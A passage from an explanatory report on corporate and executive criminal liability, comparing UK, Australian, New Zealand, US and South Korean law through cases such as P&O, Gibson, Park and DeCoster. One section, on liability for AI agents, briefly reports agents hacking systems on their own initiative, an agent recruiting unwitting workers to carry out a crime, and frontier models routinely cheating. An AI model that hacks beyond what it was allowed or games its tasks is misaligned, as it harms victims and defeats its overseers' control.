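The reform removes the obstacle in the Barclays case. A bank's chief executive and chief finance officer are clearly senior managers, and it no longer matters whether a committee kept the final decision. But the new rule may go too far in the other direction. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a company could be guilty of a fraud in which a manager diverted the company's own money into her account. Good safeguards are not a defence. The law firm leaves open whether prosecutors would bring such a case, since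 they must also consider the public interest. In July 2026, Osborne Clarke reported that no one had yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the rule.

Section 250 would have made much less difference in the ferry case. If no senior manager at P&O had committed manslaughter, there was no crime to attribute to the company. The new rule changes whose crimes count as the company's, but it does not let prosecutors combine what several managers knew. A company whose managers each know a little can therefore still avoid conviction.

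### Making the company prove its precautions

Another group of offences makes companies liable for the crimes of much more junior people. Since 2010 Parliament has created offences of failing to prevent bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion, and fraud. Under section 199 of the 2023 Act, which covers fraud, prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation, such as an employee or agent, committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

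Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the offender's rank does not matter, and the company must give evidence about its own systems. If such an offence had existed for deaths at sea, P&O would have had to explain why it had refused to fit a warning light. It could have cited its 60,000 safe crossings, but the five earlier sailings with open doors would have been hard to explain. The prosecution would still have failed before reaching that stage, because these offences require a person to have committed the underlying crime, and none of the seven defendants was convicted.

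The Law Commission considered extending the model beyond economic crime. Its 2022 paper listed computer misuse as one possibility, four years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Such an extension would cover an employee who hacked a rival for the company's benefit.

### The American rule, and adding up what employees know

Under the American rule of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime if any employee, from a warehouse clerk to a director, commits it in the course of the job intending to benefit the company. The Law Commission rejected this as a general rule for England.

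P&O would probably have escaped conviction under the American rule too. The person closest to the disaster was an assistant bosun asleep in his cabin, and he was not trying to benefit the company. The rule fits a salesman paying a bribe to win a contract much better than it fits an accident that several people failed to prevent.

Some lawyers would go further and treat the company as knowing everything its employees know between them. The Fraud Lawyers Association recommended a version of this collective knowledge approach to the Law Commission, in which a court could add together facts that the company could reasonably be expected to know. Of the proposed reforms, this one addresses the ferry case most directly, because a court could treat the company as knowing about both the five earlier sailings and the refused lights.

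Knowledge is only part of the guilty mind that most crimes require. Suppose one bank clerk knows that a customer deposits cash every Friday, another knows that the customer has no business that takes cash, and neither has any reason to talk to the other. Together these facts look suspicious, but nobody at the bank knew both. It is reasonable to blame the bank for keeping the clerks apart, but only for negligence. To convict it of deliberately helping a criminal, a court would have to find an intention that no one had. The Association limits the rule to facts the company should reasonably have known, which makes it fairer by bringing it closer to negligence.

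### Fault in the culture or the system

Australian federal law lets courts find some kinds of fault, including intention, in the company itself. A company can be liable for acts that its culture permitted or encouraged, and its policies and procedures are evidence of that culture. An inquiry aptly described P&O as infected with sloppiness.

The Law Commission rejected this too as a general rule. Responding to its consultation, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales thought the public would readily understand a rule that punished companies for tolerating crime, and that prosecutors would find it easier to use. But the Institute feared that applying the rule to crime generally could go too far. A company's culture may also be hard to prove. Its written policies usually forbid crime, and witnesses will disagree about how staff really behaved.

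Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, suggested to the Commission that an organisation's intentions be inferred from its policies, procedures and processes, much as a person's use of a map shows where she intends to go. For example, a bank would find it hard to call fees accidental if its software charged them to customers the bank knew were dead.

The systems approach fits P&O less well than it fits the bank. The ferry's departure routine had no reliable check that the doors were shut, and the company had refused to add one. That is good evidence of carelessness, possibly recklessness, but not of an intention to sink the ship. If the charge had required intention, the company would have been acquitted even after a thorough study of its system.

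### When no person did the act

In the P&O ferry case, the relevant knowledge was spread among many people, but each piece was known to someone. AI agents add another problem. If an agent breaks into a computer system on its own initiative, there may be nobody at the company who intended it or knew about it.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, uses the term "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee. Krook's main example is an AI agent that hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Each worker may think the task is innocent. The user who started the agent may have asked for something lawful, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind or the capacity to commit a crime.

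Most of the rules in this section then cannot apply. Section 250 requires a senior manager who has committed an offence, the failure-to-prevent offences require an associated person, and the American rule requires an employee. This gap exists only for offences that depend on someone's guilty mind. The 2007 Act should apply as usual if a company's grossly careless management of an AI system killed someone, as should the ordinary safety duties if the system put people at risk. The harder cases are hacking, fraud and other crimes in which nobody is physically in danger.

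A developer may be unable to predict that an AI agent will attack a particular company on a particular day, but a negligence rule normally requires only that it could foresee the kind of thing that may go wrong. Slabe cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, which found that these models routinely tried to cheat. A company that has read the report can foresee this kind of problem.

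### Treating the AI as an employee

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed adapting the American rule to AI. His article *Employed Algorithms* (2023) is part of a line of work that applies the law of employers and agents to software. As Slabe summarises the proposal, companies no longer act only through human beings. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's. Courts could infer the company's guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

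The attraction of treating AI agents like employees is that legislators would not need to write new crimes. If a company would be guilty of hacking when an employee broke into a rival's servers, it could also be guilty when its AI agent did so.

The comparison between AI agents and employees may not hold. Employers can watch their staff, reward good conduct and dismiss people who break the rules. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that monitoring and incentives may not work on AI agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. But a developer, unlike an employer, can retrain the agent, restrict every copy of it at once or switch it off. If the law holds employers responsible because they have control, the case for holding developers responsible is at least as strong, although their control is different and sometimes fails.

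### A new offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe admires Diamantis's proposal but prefers a new offence based on the failure-to-prevent model. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. They would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could not avoid liability on the grounds that it had never released the model. The company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

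He gives three reasons for preferring this to treating the AI as an employee. Under the employee model, a company's safeguards have no bearing on whether it is guilty, so careful and reckless developers would be treated the same. That model would also require a court to infer a guilty mind from evidence of a pattern of conduct, and METR has described how complex and expensive it is to investigate what AI agents did. Finally, under the approach he prefers, prosecutors would prove the harm and its connection to the company's system, and would not have to fit a machine's behaviour to the definition of a crime written for people.

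The point about safeguards is the most important, though it matters less in practice because prosecutors in England already treat an effective compliance programme as a reason not to charge a company. Under the employee model, a careful company would depend on the prosecutor's goodwill, whereas under Slabe's offence it could insist that a court judge its precautions, and the public would hear the evidence.

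The evidence about patterns is a less convincing reason. Slabe's offence might avoid the question of what the agents were trying to do, but the prosecution would still have to show that the agents caused the harm, and the company would have to show which precautions it took and why they failed. Either proposal would require much of the expensive investigation.

Slabe also considers strict criminal liability, under which developers would be guilty however careful they had been. He is sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims. But he thinks a criminal conviction should condemn the company, and that convicting one that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation. He also worries about deterring useful work, because AI has a much wider range of beneficial uses than transporting nuclear waste, which serves one purpose.

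Slabe describes his proposal as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. British safety duties also reverse the burden, since the company has to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable, but his offence would apply only once harm had occurred. Safety inspectors can usually compare a factory with others like it, whereas frontier developers have far less settled good practice to point to. Slabe says a responsible developer would have little to worry about, but until a court had decided a few cases, developers would find it difficult to know whether their precautions were enough.

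### What easier company convictions mean for executives

Making it easier to convict companies does not necessarily put their leaders at greater legal risk. Under the 2007 Act, and under Slabe's proposal as he describes it, a company can be guilty even if no individual is at fault. He expects the effect on executives to come through their careers and reputations. A prosecutor with limited money might prefer a straightforward case against the company to a difficult one against a director.

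Section 250 works differently because the company's guilt depends on a manager's. To convict the company, prosecutors must prove that the manager committed the crime, which gives them a new reason to investigate her. According to Osborne Clarke, under the prosecutors' guidance it counts in a company's favour if the company reported the offence itself, or if the crime was the isolated act of an individual. A company under suspicion therefore benefits from handing over its manager and arguing that she acted alone. This may bring out evidence that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it may also lead companies to blame a manager for decisions that her superiors encouraged.

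The change also affects executives above the person who committed the crime. Many statutes have a consent or connivance clause like section 37, which can make a director liable only if the company has committed an offence. Suppose the head of research at an AI developer commits a crime under one of these statutes, and the chief executive finds out and lets it continue. Under the Barclays reasoning, the company might well have been innocent because the head of research had to answer to others, in which case the clause could not have applied to the chief executive. Since June 2026 the head of research's crime can make the company guilty, so the clause can apply to the chief executive. No court has yet tested this combination.

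Some of these clauses also cover neglect. If the head of research commits a crime that requires intent, a chief executive who merely failed to supervise her could be convicted of the same crime. The Law Commission objected to this mismatch, and section 250 allows it to arise in more cases. A neglect clause would fit Slabe's offence better, because the company's fault under that offence would also be a kind of negligence. The prosecution would still have to prove the executive's neglect, even though the company would have to disprove its own.

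## What do Australia's officer duties and industrial manslaughter offences add?

A British prosecutor who charges a director under section 37 must prove that the company committed an offence. In most of Australia, directors and senior managers have their own safety duty, which they can breach even if there has been no accident and the company has not been convicted. Every Australian jurisdiction also has an offence of industrial manslaughter for the most serious cases in which someone dies.

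The officer's duty is in section 27 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, which Australia's governments drafted together and then passed separately. According to Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws*, the Commonwealth, both territories and every state except Victoria have adopted it. New Zealand copied the duty in 2015, after an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men.

### What an officer has to do

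The duty holder under the model Act is a "person conducting a business or undertaking", which usually means a company. Section 27 requires the company's officers to exercise due diligence to ensure it meets its safety duties. Comcare, the federal regulator, describes this in its *Regulatory guide* as a proactive duty, separate from the company's own.

Safe Work Australia's *The Health and Safety Duty of an Officer* explains that "officer" takes its meaning from Australian company law. The term includes directors, company secretaries and anyone who takes part in decisions affecting the whole or a substantial part of the business. *Officer due diligence*, by the New South Wales regulator SafeWork NSW, lists examples including chief executives, finance chiefs, some senior managers and the liquidators of a failed company. Unpaid volunteers on a board also owe the duty, but prosecutors can't charge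 them with neglecting it. The manager of one shop in a chain would normally fall outside the definition, as under section 37.

Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to do six things:

1. Learn about health and safety, and stay up to date.
2. Understand what the company does and how its work could hurt people.
3. See that the company has suitable people, equipment and procedures for controlling those dangers, and uses them.
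4. See that reports of accidents and hazards reach people who will act on them in time.
5. See that the company has working procedures for meeting its legal duties.
6. Check that the resources and procedures in steps 3 to 5 exist in practice as well as on paper.

Officers are held to a lower standard than the company, which must do everything reasonably practicable to keep people safe. According to New South Wales judgments that Justice Gault quoted in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026), an officer has to see that there is a system for complying with the law and supervise it adequately, but does not have to ensure anyone's safety or take every practicable measure.

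Breaching the duty is an offence, and the maximum penalty depends on how dangerous and blameworthy the failure was. The table gives the maximum penalties in Australian dollars for an officer under the model Act as first drafted.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Officer's original maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | She recklessly exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury | $600,000, five years in prison, or both |
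| Category 2 | Her breach exposed someone to such a risk | $300,000 |
| Category 3 | She breached the duty | $100,000 |

Governments have since raised these figures, and Safe Work Australia increases the model law's fines with inflation every July. New South Wales also counts gross negligence as Category 1. The NSW Parliament research paper *Industrial manslaughter laws* states that the state's maximum prison term for a Category 1 offence would double to ten years in July 2024.

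Prosecutors can act before an accident happens. Bartier Perry's *SSE Roofing NSW workplace safety lessons from fall case* describes how an inspector saw two men on a roof with incomplete scaffolding and no harnesses, at risk of falling about 6.2 metres. The state prosecuted the roofing company for exposing them to that risk. It also prosecuted the sole director, Simon Semaan, for failing to check that the company was applying its safety systems or to arrange proper supervision while he was away.

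A court can convict an officer under section 27 whether or not it convicts the company. Justice Gault held that the company's failures were only background to the charge against its chief executive under New Zealand's equivalent provision.

### The same reactor under both laws

Suppose the chemical plant run by Anna, the operations director from the earlier example, is in Queensland, and she can show she never saw the email about the reactor's faulty relief valve.

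In Britain, a competent plant manager's false report that every valve had passed would probably protect her from liability, unless something else, such as a blank in the March test report, should have made her ask questions.

The Queensland prosecutor could instead start with Anna's job and ask how the results of failed tests reached someone who could shut the reactor down. If the only channel was an email to one busy director, the process was poor, and Anna could have noticed that in January, before the valve failed. The false report would help her, since officers may rely on competent staff, but the prosecutor could still ask what she had done to find out whether such reports were reliable, such as having a sample of them checked against the valves.

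If Anna read the email and ignored it, she would face liability under either law, but the penalties differ. A British court can imprison a director for neglect. Under the model Act, a failure of due diligence alone leads to a fine, and prison requires recklessness or, in some places, gross negligence. Section 27 applies to more conduct than section 37 but punishes ordinary neglect less severely.

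The main argument for a separate duty is that a derivative one rewards ignorance. New Zealand's old law applied to officers who had directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in the company's failure. The Royal Commission on the Pike River disaster thought this law inadequate for making the people who govern a company play their part in managing safety, because a director who knew nothing was hard to convict. That criticism applies less to section 37, which also covers neglect, but section 27 goes further by requiring directors to make sure that warning signs reach them.

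### Industrial manslaughter

The three categories punish exposing people to danger. Industrial manslaughter applies only when someone has died, and Beech, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, calls it an "outcome-based" offence. If two mining companies neglect their roofs equally badly but only one roof collapses and kills a miner, only that company can face this charge.

A prosecutor must generally prove that the defendant owed the victim a safety duty, that conduct in breach of that duty caused the death, and that the defendant was at fault to the degree the statute requires, which varies. After an accident killed four people at the Dreamworld theme park in 2016, politicians promised tougher laws. *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws* (Neilson, 2026) describes the resulting laws as an inconsistent patchwork that lawyers struggle to navigate with confidence.

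Nine jurisdictions have the offence in force, according to Fair Work Mate's *Industrial Manslaughter Laws & Penalties by State* (2026). The table covers the four largest states and the Northern Territory, which has the heaviest maximum penalty. The prison terms come from summaries by WorkPro (*Australia's New Industrial Manslaughter Laws*) and the law firms Allens (2022), HR Legal (2024), Sparke Helmore (*Industrial manslaughter table*) and Thynne Macartney.

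| Jurisdiction | In force from | Fault required | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | 2017 (coal mines from 2020) | Negligence | 20 years |
| Northern Territory | 2020 | Recklessness or negligence | Life |
| Victoria | July 2020 | Negligence | 25 years |
| Western Australia | March 2022 | Knowing that death or serious harm was likely, and disregarding it | 20 years |
| New South Wales | September 2024 | Gross negligence | 25 years |

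All five cover individuals as well as companies, including at least the most senior officers. Negligence here means falling far below the standard of a reasonable person, not an ordinary mistake. Queensland and Western Australia have the same 20-year maximum, but a Western Australian prosecutor must also prove what the officer knew, which makes a mining executive who stays away from the site harder to convict there than in Queensland.

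The model Act has included the offence since July 2023, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals, according to the law firm Maddocks. Maximum fines for companies range from about $10 million to $20 million. Three of the five jurisdictions in the table ban insurance against these fines, according to HFW's *Understanding Industrial Manslaughter Offences* (2024).

Convictions are rare. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the unions that campaigned for these laws, counted six nationwide by May 2026. In 2025 alone, 180 people died at work.

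### Who gets convicted

Most of the individuals Australian courts have punished ran small businesses. The first industrial manslaughter case involved a Brisbane scrap metal yard where a worker died in 2019. In 2020 the court fined the company $3 million and gave its two directors suspended ten-month prison terms.

Victoria's first workplace manslaughter case was against LH Holding, a stonemasonry company, after a worker died in a crushing accident at its factory in Somerton. The company and its sole director, Laith Hanna, pleaded guilty, and in February 2024 the judge fined the company $1.3 million. According to WorkSafe Victoria's *$1.3 million fine for workplace manslaughter* (2024), Hanna received a two-year community corrections order and had to complete 200 hours of unpaid work and a course in operating forklifts.

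Prosecutors appealed against both sentences. The newspaper Neos Kosmos reported that the Court of Appeal thought Hanna's penalty lenient but within the judge's discretion. WorkSafe Victoria's *Workplace manslaughter fine more than doubled to $3 million on appeal* (2025) reports that the court increased the company's fine by a majority decision. Only the company's punishment grew, which is odd if the purpose of personal liability is to make directors feel the penalty themselves.

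Milionis and McCrae, of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explain that Hanna was guilty because the company's offence was attributable to his failure to take reasonable care. This is derivative liability, close to "neglect" under section 37. Victoria has no officer duty like the one in section 27, but a bill introduced there in 2026 would create personal due diligence duties for officers.

Western Australia also jailed a director without the newer laws. In 2021 the owner of a small business became the first person sentenced to prison under the state's work safety legislation, after one worker died and another was seriously injured. He and his company pleaded guilty to seven charges, and he effectively conceded that its gross negligence was due to his own neglect. The company's fines totalled $605,000 (Skevington, Jasper and Siow, 2021, *WA director jailed for workplace fatality*). When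 one person runs the whole firm, his part in its failures is fairly easy to prove under simpler laws.

The newest cases have brought larger fines for companies. In March 2026 a jury convicted the contractor Mastermyne of industrial manslaughter over a 2021 roof collapse in a Queensland coal mine that killed a 62-year-old miner. The company had supported the roof with only sprayed concrete, an unusual and risky method in those conditions. According to Mondaq's *Safety Update* (2026), the $7 million fine is a national record, and the company has appealed. The conviction was the first under Queensland's coal mining law, though the headline of HR Legal's *Queensland Records First Industrial Manslaughter Conviction* (2026) wrongly implies it was the first in the state.

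A Victorian court fined the bakery operator Risham Nominees $3.4 million after a worker fell four metres while removing roof panels. There was a harness on site, but nobody used it. The judge found the risk "readily foreseeable" and said the director, Samir Hamod, should have been aware of it, according to AAP's *Bread company fined $3.4m over workplace manslaughter*.

A New South Wales case from April 2026 separates the company's fault from the officer's more clearly. A worker at Young Mining Company was investigating a blockage when he slipped into an unguarded chute. He pulled the emergency stop, but the machine kept running and partly buried him. The court found the company guilty of gross negligence, a Category 1 offence. It convicted the managing director of the Category 2 offence of failing to exercise due diligence, according to Hamilton Locke's *Bad things come in threes*. Under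 section 37 he would have been guilty of the company's offence, but here the prosecutor could choose a charge that matched his own failure.

Executives of large companies rarely appear in the record of convictions. NSW Parliament's paper found only four successful Category 1 prosecutions in the state between 2012 and 2024, all against companies. When SafeWork NSW's list of convictions includes a well-known company, the company may be the only defendant. Kellogg, for example, paid $510,000 in September 2025 after a truck knocked over a scissor lift with two workers inside.

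### How much a director can delegate

In a small firm the director may set up the scaffold himself, but in a larger one he hires someone to look after safety. In 2024 a New South Wales court had to decide how far hiring that person protects the director from liability.

Mitchell Doble was the sole director of Miller Logistics, a freight company with eight depots. In November 2020 a forklift at its Tamworth depot struck and badly injured a visiting truck driver. The company had told people to stay three metres away from moving machinery but had no marked loading zone or barriers, which would have cost very little. SA Business Chamber's *WHS uniform laws lead to important precedent case* reports that the regulator had also served the company with three improvement notices over three years about poor controls at its depots.

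The court convicted the company and acquitted Doble. According to Sowden and Au, of the law firm Mills Oakley, the court reasoned that an officer does not have to do everything the company must do, and that Doble had engaged an employee to deal with health and safety. The failure to insist on separating forklifts from pedestrians was therefore the company's, not his.

The acquittal is hard to reconcile with the sixth step. A director who receives three official notices about his depots has good reason to check whether his safety manager has fixed the problems. The prosecution may have argued its case badly. New Zealand's maritime regulator later said that the prosecutors in *Doble* had not specified the director's failures, including his failure to question what his manager told him. The judge who tried Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Auckland's port, also found the acquittal difficult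 to reconcile with the facts.

A Queensland magistrate reached a similar decision the same year, in a case about a zipline accident that killed one customer and seriously injured another. The magistrate acquitted Ms Walshaw, a former director of the company that ran the zipline, because she had relied on an experienced operations manager. Forno (2024), in *Officer acquitted of alleged breach of WHS due diligence duty*, says that officers who delegate to qualified staff can take "some comfort" from the case but must still oversee the safety system. Because his firm defended Walshaw, his warning deserves more weight than his reassurance.

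The judge in Gibson's trial discussed three older New South Wales cases against directors who were not hands-on managers of small firms, and in each the defence had failed. But the law at that time treated a director as guilty of the company's offence unless he could prove that he had used "all due diligence" or had been in no position to influence the company. Under section 27, the prosecutor must prove that the director fell short, and in a company with several layers of management the evidence may be spread among dozens of people.

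### The chief executive of a large port

Gibson's case is the best test so far of an officer's duty in a large organisation. From 2011 to 2021 he ran Ports of Auckland, New Zealand's biggest import port, which had about 650 employees and operated 24 hours a day. On the night of 30 August 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, a 31-year-old stevedore, was securing containers on a ship. A crane lifting other containers nearby accidentally picked up an extra one, which broke loose and killed him.

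The port had a rule that nobody should be within three container widths (about 7.3 metres) of a working crane. A foreman had let Kalati and a colleague work inside that distance. The company pleaded guilty to safety offences, admitting the foreman's mistake and wider failures in training and supervision. Prosecutors charged Gibson under New Zealand's equivalent of section 27. His lawyer said he was the first officer of a large and complex organisation to be convicted of failing in this duty.

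Gibson had delegated a great deal. The port had a specialist safety team of ten, whose head reported to the deputy chief executive. Supervisors checked the stevedores on each shift and recorded what they saw in a database. The manager in charge of stevedoring was three levels below Gibson. The board's chair testified that Gibson was "doing a lot" and had never hesitated to spend money on safety. Even the prosecution's main expert accepted that he was diligent and cared about his workers.

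He had also noticed years earlier that men were working under suspended containers, and had introduced special platforms to protect them. Since at least 2016 he had known that the port should look for physical safeguards and not rely only on workers' behaviour. After another fatal accident in 2018, he was on notice that the company was bad at finding out how people actually did their jobs, which the judges called "work as done". A March 2019 report to the board warned that its own figures on accidents and near misses were probably incomplete.

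Gibson did not know that stevedores on the night shift were cutting corners and breaking the crane rule. His managers had not told him, and the database did not show it. Justice Gault accepted this. He also accepted that Gibson had not deliberately ignored these practices, and that nobody could expect a chief executive to know the details of how stevedores secure containers.

But Gault upheld the conviction because Gibson had not done enough to find out whether workers followed the rule. He should have wanted better measures of compliance than a count of safety observations, particularly at night. The stevedoring manager had proposed dividing the workforce into crews, each with a leader who could watch them properly. Senior managers rejected this in 2019 without telling Gibson. The manager proposed a version of it again in mid-2020, and the court concluded that Gibson must have known about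 that one. When that proposal also failed, the manager sent trainers to observe the night shift, but this also stopped, and Gibson should have asked why. After Kalati's death, the port quickly introduced physical safeguards that had already been available.

The trial court fined Gibson NZ$130,000 out of a possible NZ$300,000, plus NZ$60,000 towards the prosecution's costs, but acquitted him over a separate change to working arrangements during the pandemic. On appeal, Gault thought the trial judge had somewhat overstated Gibson's culpability but left the fine unchanged. The regulator, Maritime NZ, welcomed the ruling in *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026).

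The defence was strongest on the evidence of what a reasonable chief executive would have done. Prosecutors called nobody from another port and none of the ten people who reported directly to Gibson. They relied mainly on an Australian accident investigator who had reviewed documents, and who seemed to accept that the accident might not have happened if the port had had another six months to improve. Defence witnesses said Gibson was doing as much as any comparable executive in New Zealand, or more. Gault agreed that the trial judge had too readily discounted evidence of what other executives did, but he held that "reasonable" does not necessarily mean average, since a whole industry may be careless. That principle is sound, but it makes it hard for executives to know the standard in advance.

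Gault acknowledged the obvious danger of hindsight in such a case. The conviction still looks justified insofar as it rests on the March 2019 report. Gibson was responsible for a hazard that he knew could kill, and the board had a written warning that the information about it was unreliable. A British prosecutor could probably have argued neglect on the same facts, because that warning put Gibson on enquiry. The New Zealand duty made the prosecution's task easier in one respect, because it was enough to prove that Gibson's failure had exposed workers to the risk and had made the company's breach materially more likely.

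Gibson's lawyer also objected that the trial judge had held Gibson's active interest in safety against him, although Doble's had counted in Doble's favour. Gault agreed that courts must not judge a hands-on executive more harshly than a remote one with the same responsibilities. But an executive who visits the wharf will learn more, and prosecutors will be able to prove what he knew. The law can offset this disadvantage only by treating the remote executive's ignorance as a failure in itself.

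Gault insisted that his decision was consistent with *Doble* and Walshaw's acquittal because each case depends on its facts. This gives other executives little firm guidance, except that they must check what they delegate. Cull (2026), in *Why doing a lot still wasn't enough*, considers the ruling important for Australian officers too, although it does not bind Australian courts. New Zealand's government is already trying to narrow the officer's duty.

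Proving Gibson's failures in managing one hazard in one part of the port took a seven-week trial, with more than 2,400 pages of testimony and 4,340 pages of exhibits. Prosecutors charged none of the directors, although the board had ultimate oversight of safety and had set some of the priorities that Gibson followed. Hanna, who ran his company alone, pleaded guilty. A regulator with a fixed budget can bring many cases like Hanna's for what one case like Gibson's costs.

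## Can a chief executive be convicted because of the post held?

Gibson's trial was long because prosecutors had to work out what a competent head of a port would have noticed about one hazard. American food and drug law and a recent South Korean statute both make it easier to convict the person at the top. Under the American law, prosecutors mainly have to prove that an officer had the power to prevent the offence, whether or not he knew about it. The South Korean statute gives whoever runs a company a personal duty to set up and fund a safety system, and a breach that leads to a worker's death carries at least a year in prison or a heavy fine. Neither country convicts executives for their title alone, though American courts have come close to doing so.

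### The president of a drug wholesaler

The American rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping two mislabelled drugs and an adulterated one. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts.

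An appeal court threw out the conviction because it thought the law applied only to the company, unless the company was a mere front for its president. The Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through individuals, and that if prosecutors could pursue only the company, its fines would become what a committee of Congress had called a "license fee" for an illegitimate business. He added that Congress had chosen not to require any awareness of wrongdoing. It put the risk on the sellers of drugs, who at least have the opportunity to find out whether the drugs are safe, because buyers are helpless.

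Frankfurter refused to say which employees had a close enough connection to the offence, and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that the statute didn't mention company officers and that nobody had shown Dotterweich was personally guilty. Frankfurter's refusal strengthens this objection, because an executive could read both the statute and the judgment without learning whether the offence applied to him.

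### Rats in the warehouse

The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found similar conditions in the Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to him again. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

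Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the Baltimore letter, the company's head of legal affairs had told him the local vice president was already dealing with the problem, and he did not believe he could usefully have done more. But he agreed under cross-examination that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

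The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove any other wrongful act. The trial judge had told the jury that being president did not in itself make Park guilty. His authority was easy to show, because a company bylaw gave the chief executive "general and active supervision" of its business and employees.

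An officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The Court demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not the impossible. The defence is narrow for a chief executive. The judges were willing to assume that nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, but that did not mean a president was unable to deal with elementary hygiene in 16 warehouses.

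Park's better argument was that he had reasonably relied on his staff. The 1970 letter weakened that argument because it had alerted him that his system of delegation was not working, and almost the same people were responsible for hygiene in both cities. Without the letter, the jury would have heard that Park learned of a problem and was told that a senior manager was fixing it. The Court's test might still have allowed a conviction, but jurors would have had a good reason to acquit. The March 2019 report to the board in Auckland weakened Gibson's defence in much the same way.

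Three justices dissented. Justice Stewart read the majority's rule as a negligence standard and agreed with it, but he thought the jury had never heard it. The trial judge had told jurors to decide whether Park had "authority and responsibility" in the situation, without explaining what Park should have done. To Stewart, this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded he was guilty. The majority did not say clearly whether a careful officer could be convicted, and this became important once prosecutors sought prison sentences.

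### Three months for infected eggs

In 2010 about 56,000 Americans caught salmonella from contaminated eggs, according to an official estimate. Officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Jack DeCoster owned it and his son Peter was chief operating officer. *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on their sentences, reports that inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building. It also reports that employees had bribed a government inspector and that the company had falsified safety records. Tests of the hens and barns had come back positive for salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010.

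Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither knew the eggs were infected when the company sold them. The DeCosters accepted that they had enough authority to have stopped the sales if they had known. The trial judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison.

The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution did not allow prison for people who had done nothing wrong themselves. Two of the three judges rejected the appeal, for partly different reasons. The lead opinion held that an officer is liable for his own failure to prevent the violation and that the DeCosters had been negligent, but also that a conviction does not require a guilty mind. Judge Gruender voted to uphold the sentences only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He thought that jailing an officer purely for a subordinate's offence would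 raise serious constitutional concerns. Judge Beam, dissenting, would have ruled out prison because prosecutors had conceded that nobody at the company knew of the infection.

Gruender and Beam together formed a majority against jailing a careful officer solely because of his position. An officer facing prison in that court's region could therefore reasonably argue that prosecutors must show negligence. For fines, the uncertainty from *Park* remains. The full court refused to rehear the case in September 2016, although three of its judges wanted to, according to Katten's law firm note *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*. The FDA had meanwhile removed from its procedures manual a requirement that an executive know of and take part in a violation before the agency would prosecute.

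### Why the sentences are short

Under the lead opinion in *DeCoster*, Congress can remove the requirement of a guilty mind only for minor crimes. The penalty must be relatively small, the conviction must not gravely damage the defendant's reputation, and Congress must have intended to remove the requirement. A first offence under the food and drug law carries at most a year in prison, which the court considered small. Another federal appeal court had decided that a two-year maximum for a felony was not small. The longest sentence of this kind mentioned in the ruling is nine months. The maximum rises to three years for a repeat offender, or if prosecutors prove that the defendant intended to defraud or mislead.

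A legislature that wanted to imprison executives for ten years would therefore probably have to require proof of a guilty mind. This seriously limits the use of the American rule against the gravest disasters.

The rule also applies only where Congress has created an offence that needs no guilty mind, so courts cannot simply extend it to a new industry. To decide whether Congress has done so, judges consider the nature of the statute and of the things it regulates. Food and drugs qualify because they can injure many people who cannot protect themselves. In *Staples* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man whose rifle had been altered to fire automatically could not be convicted of owning an unregistered automatic weapon without proof that he knew what the rifle could do.

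### South Korea's duty to build a safety system

In December 2018 a conveyor belt killed Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old subcontractor's worker at a South Korean power station. The 오마이뉴스 commentary *유족과 합의하면 모든 게 바뀐다... 제대로 책임 물으려면* reports that the courts acquitted the power company and its chief executive. The judges found that the company did not actually direct the subcontractor's workers, and that the chief executive had no specific duty to take safety measures. South Korea's response was the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022.

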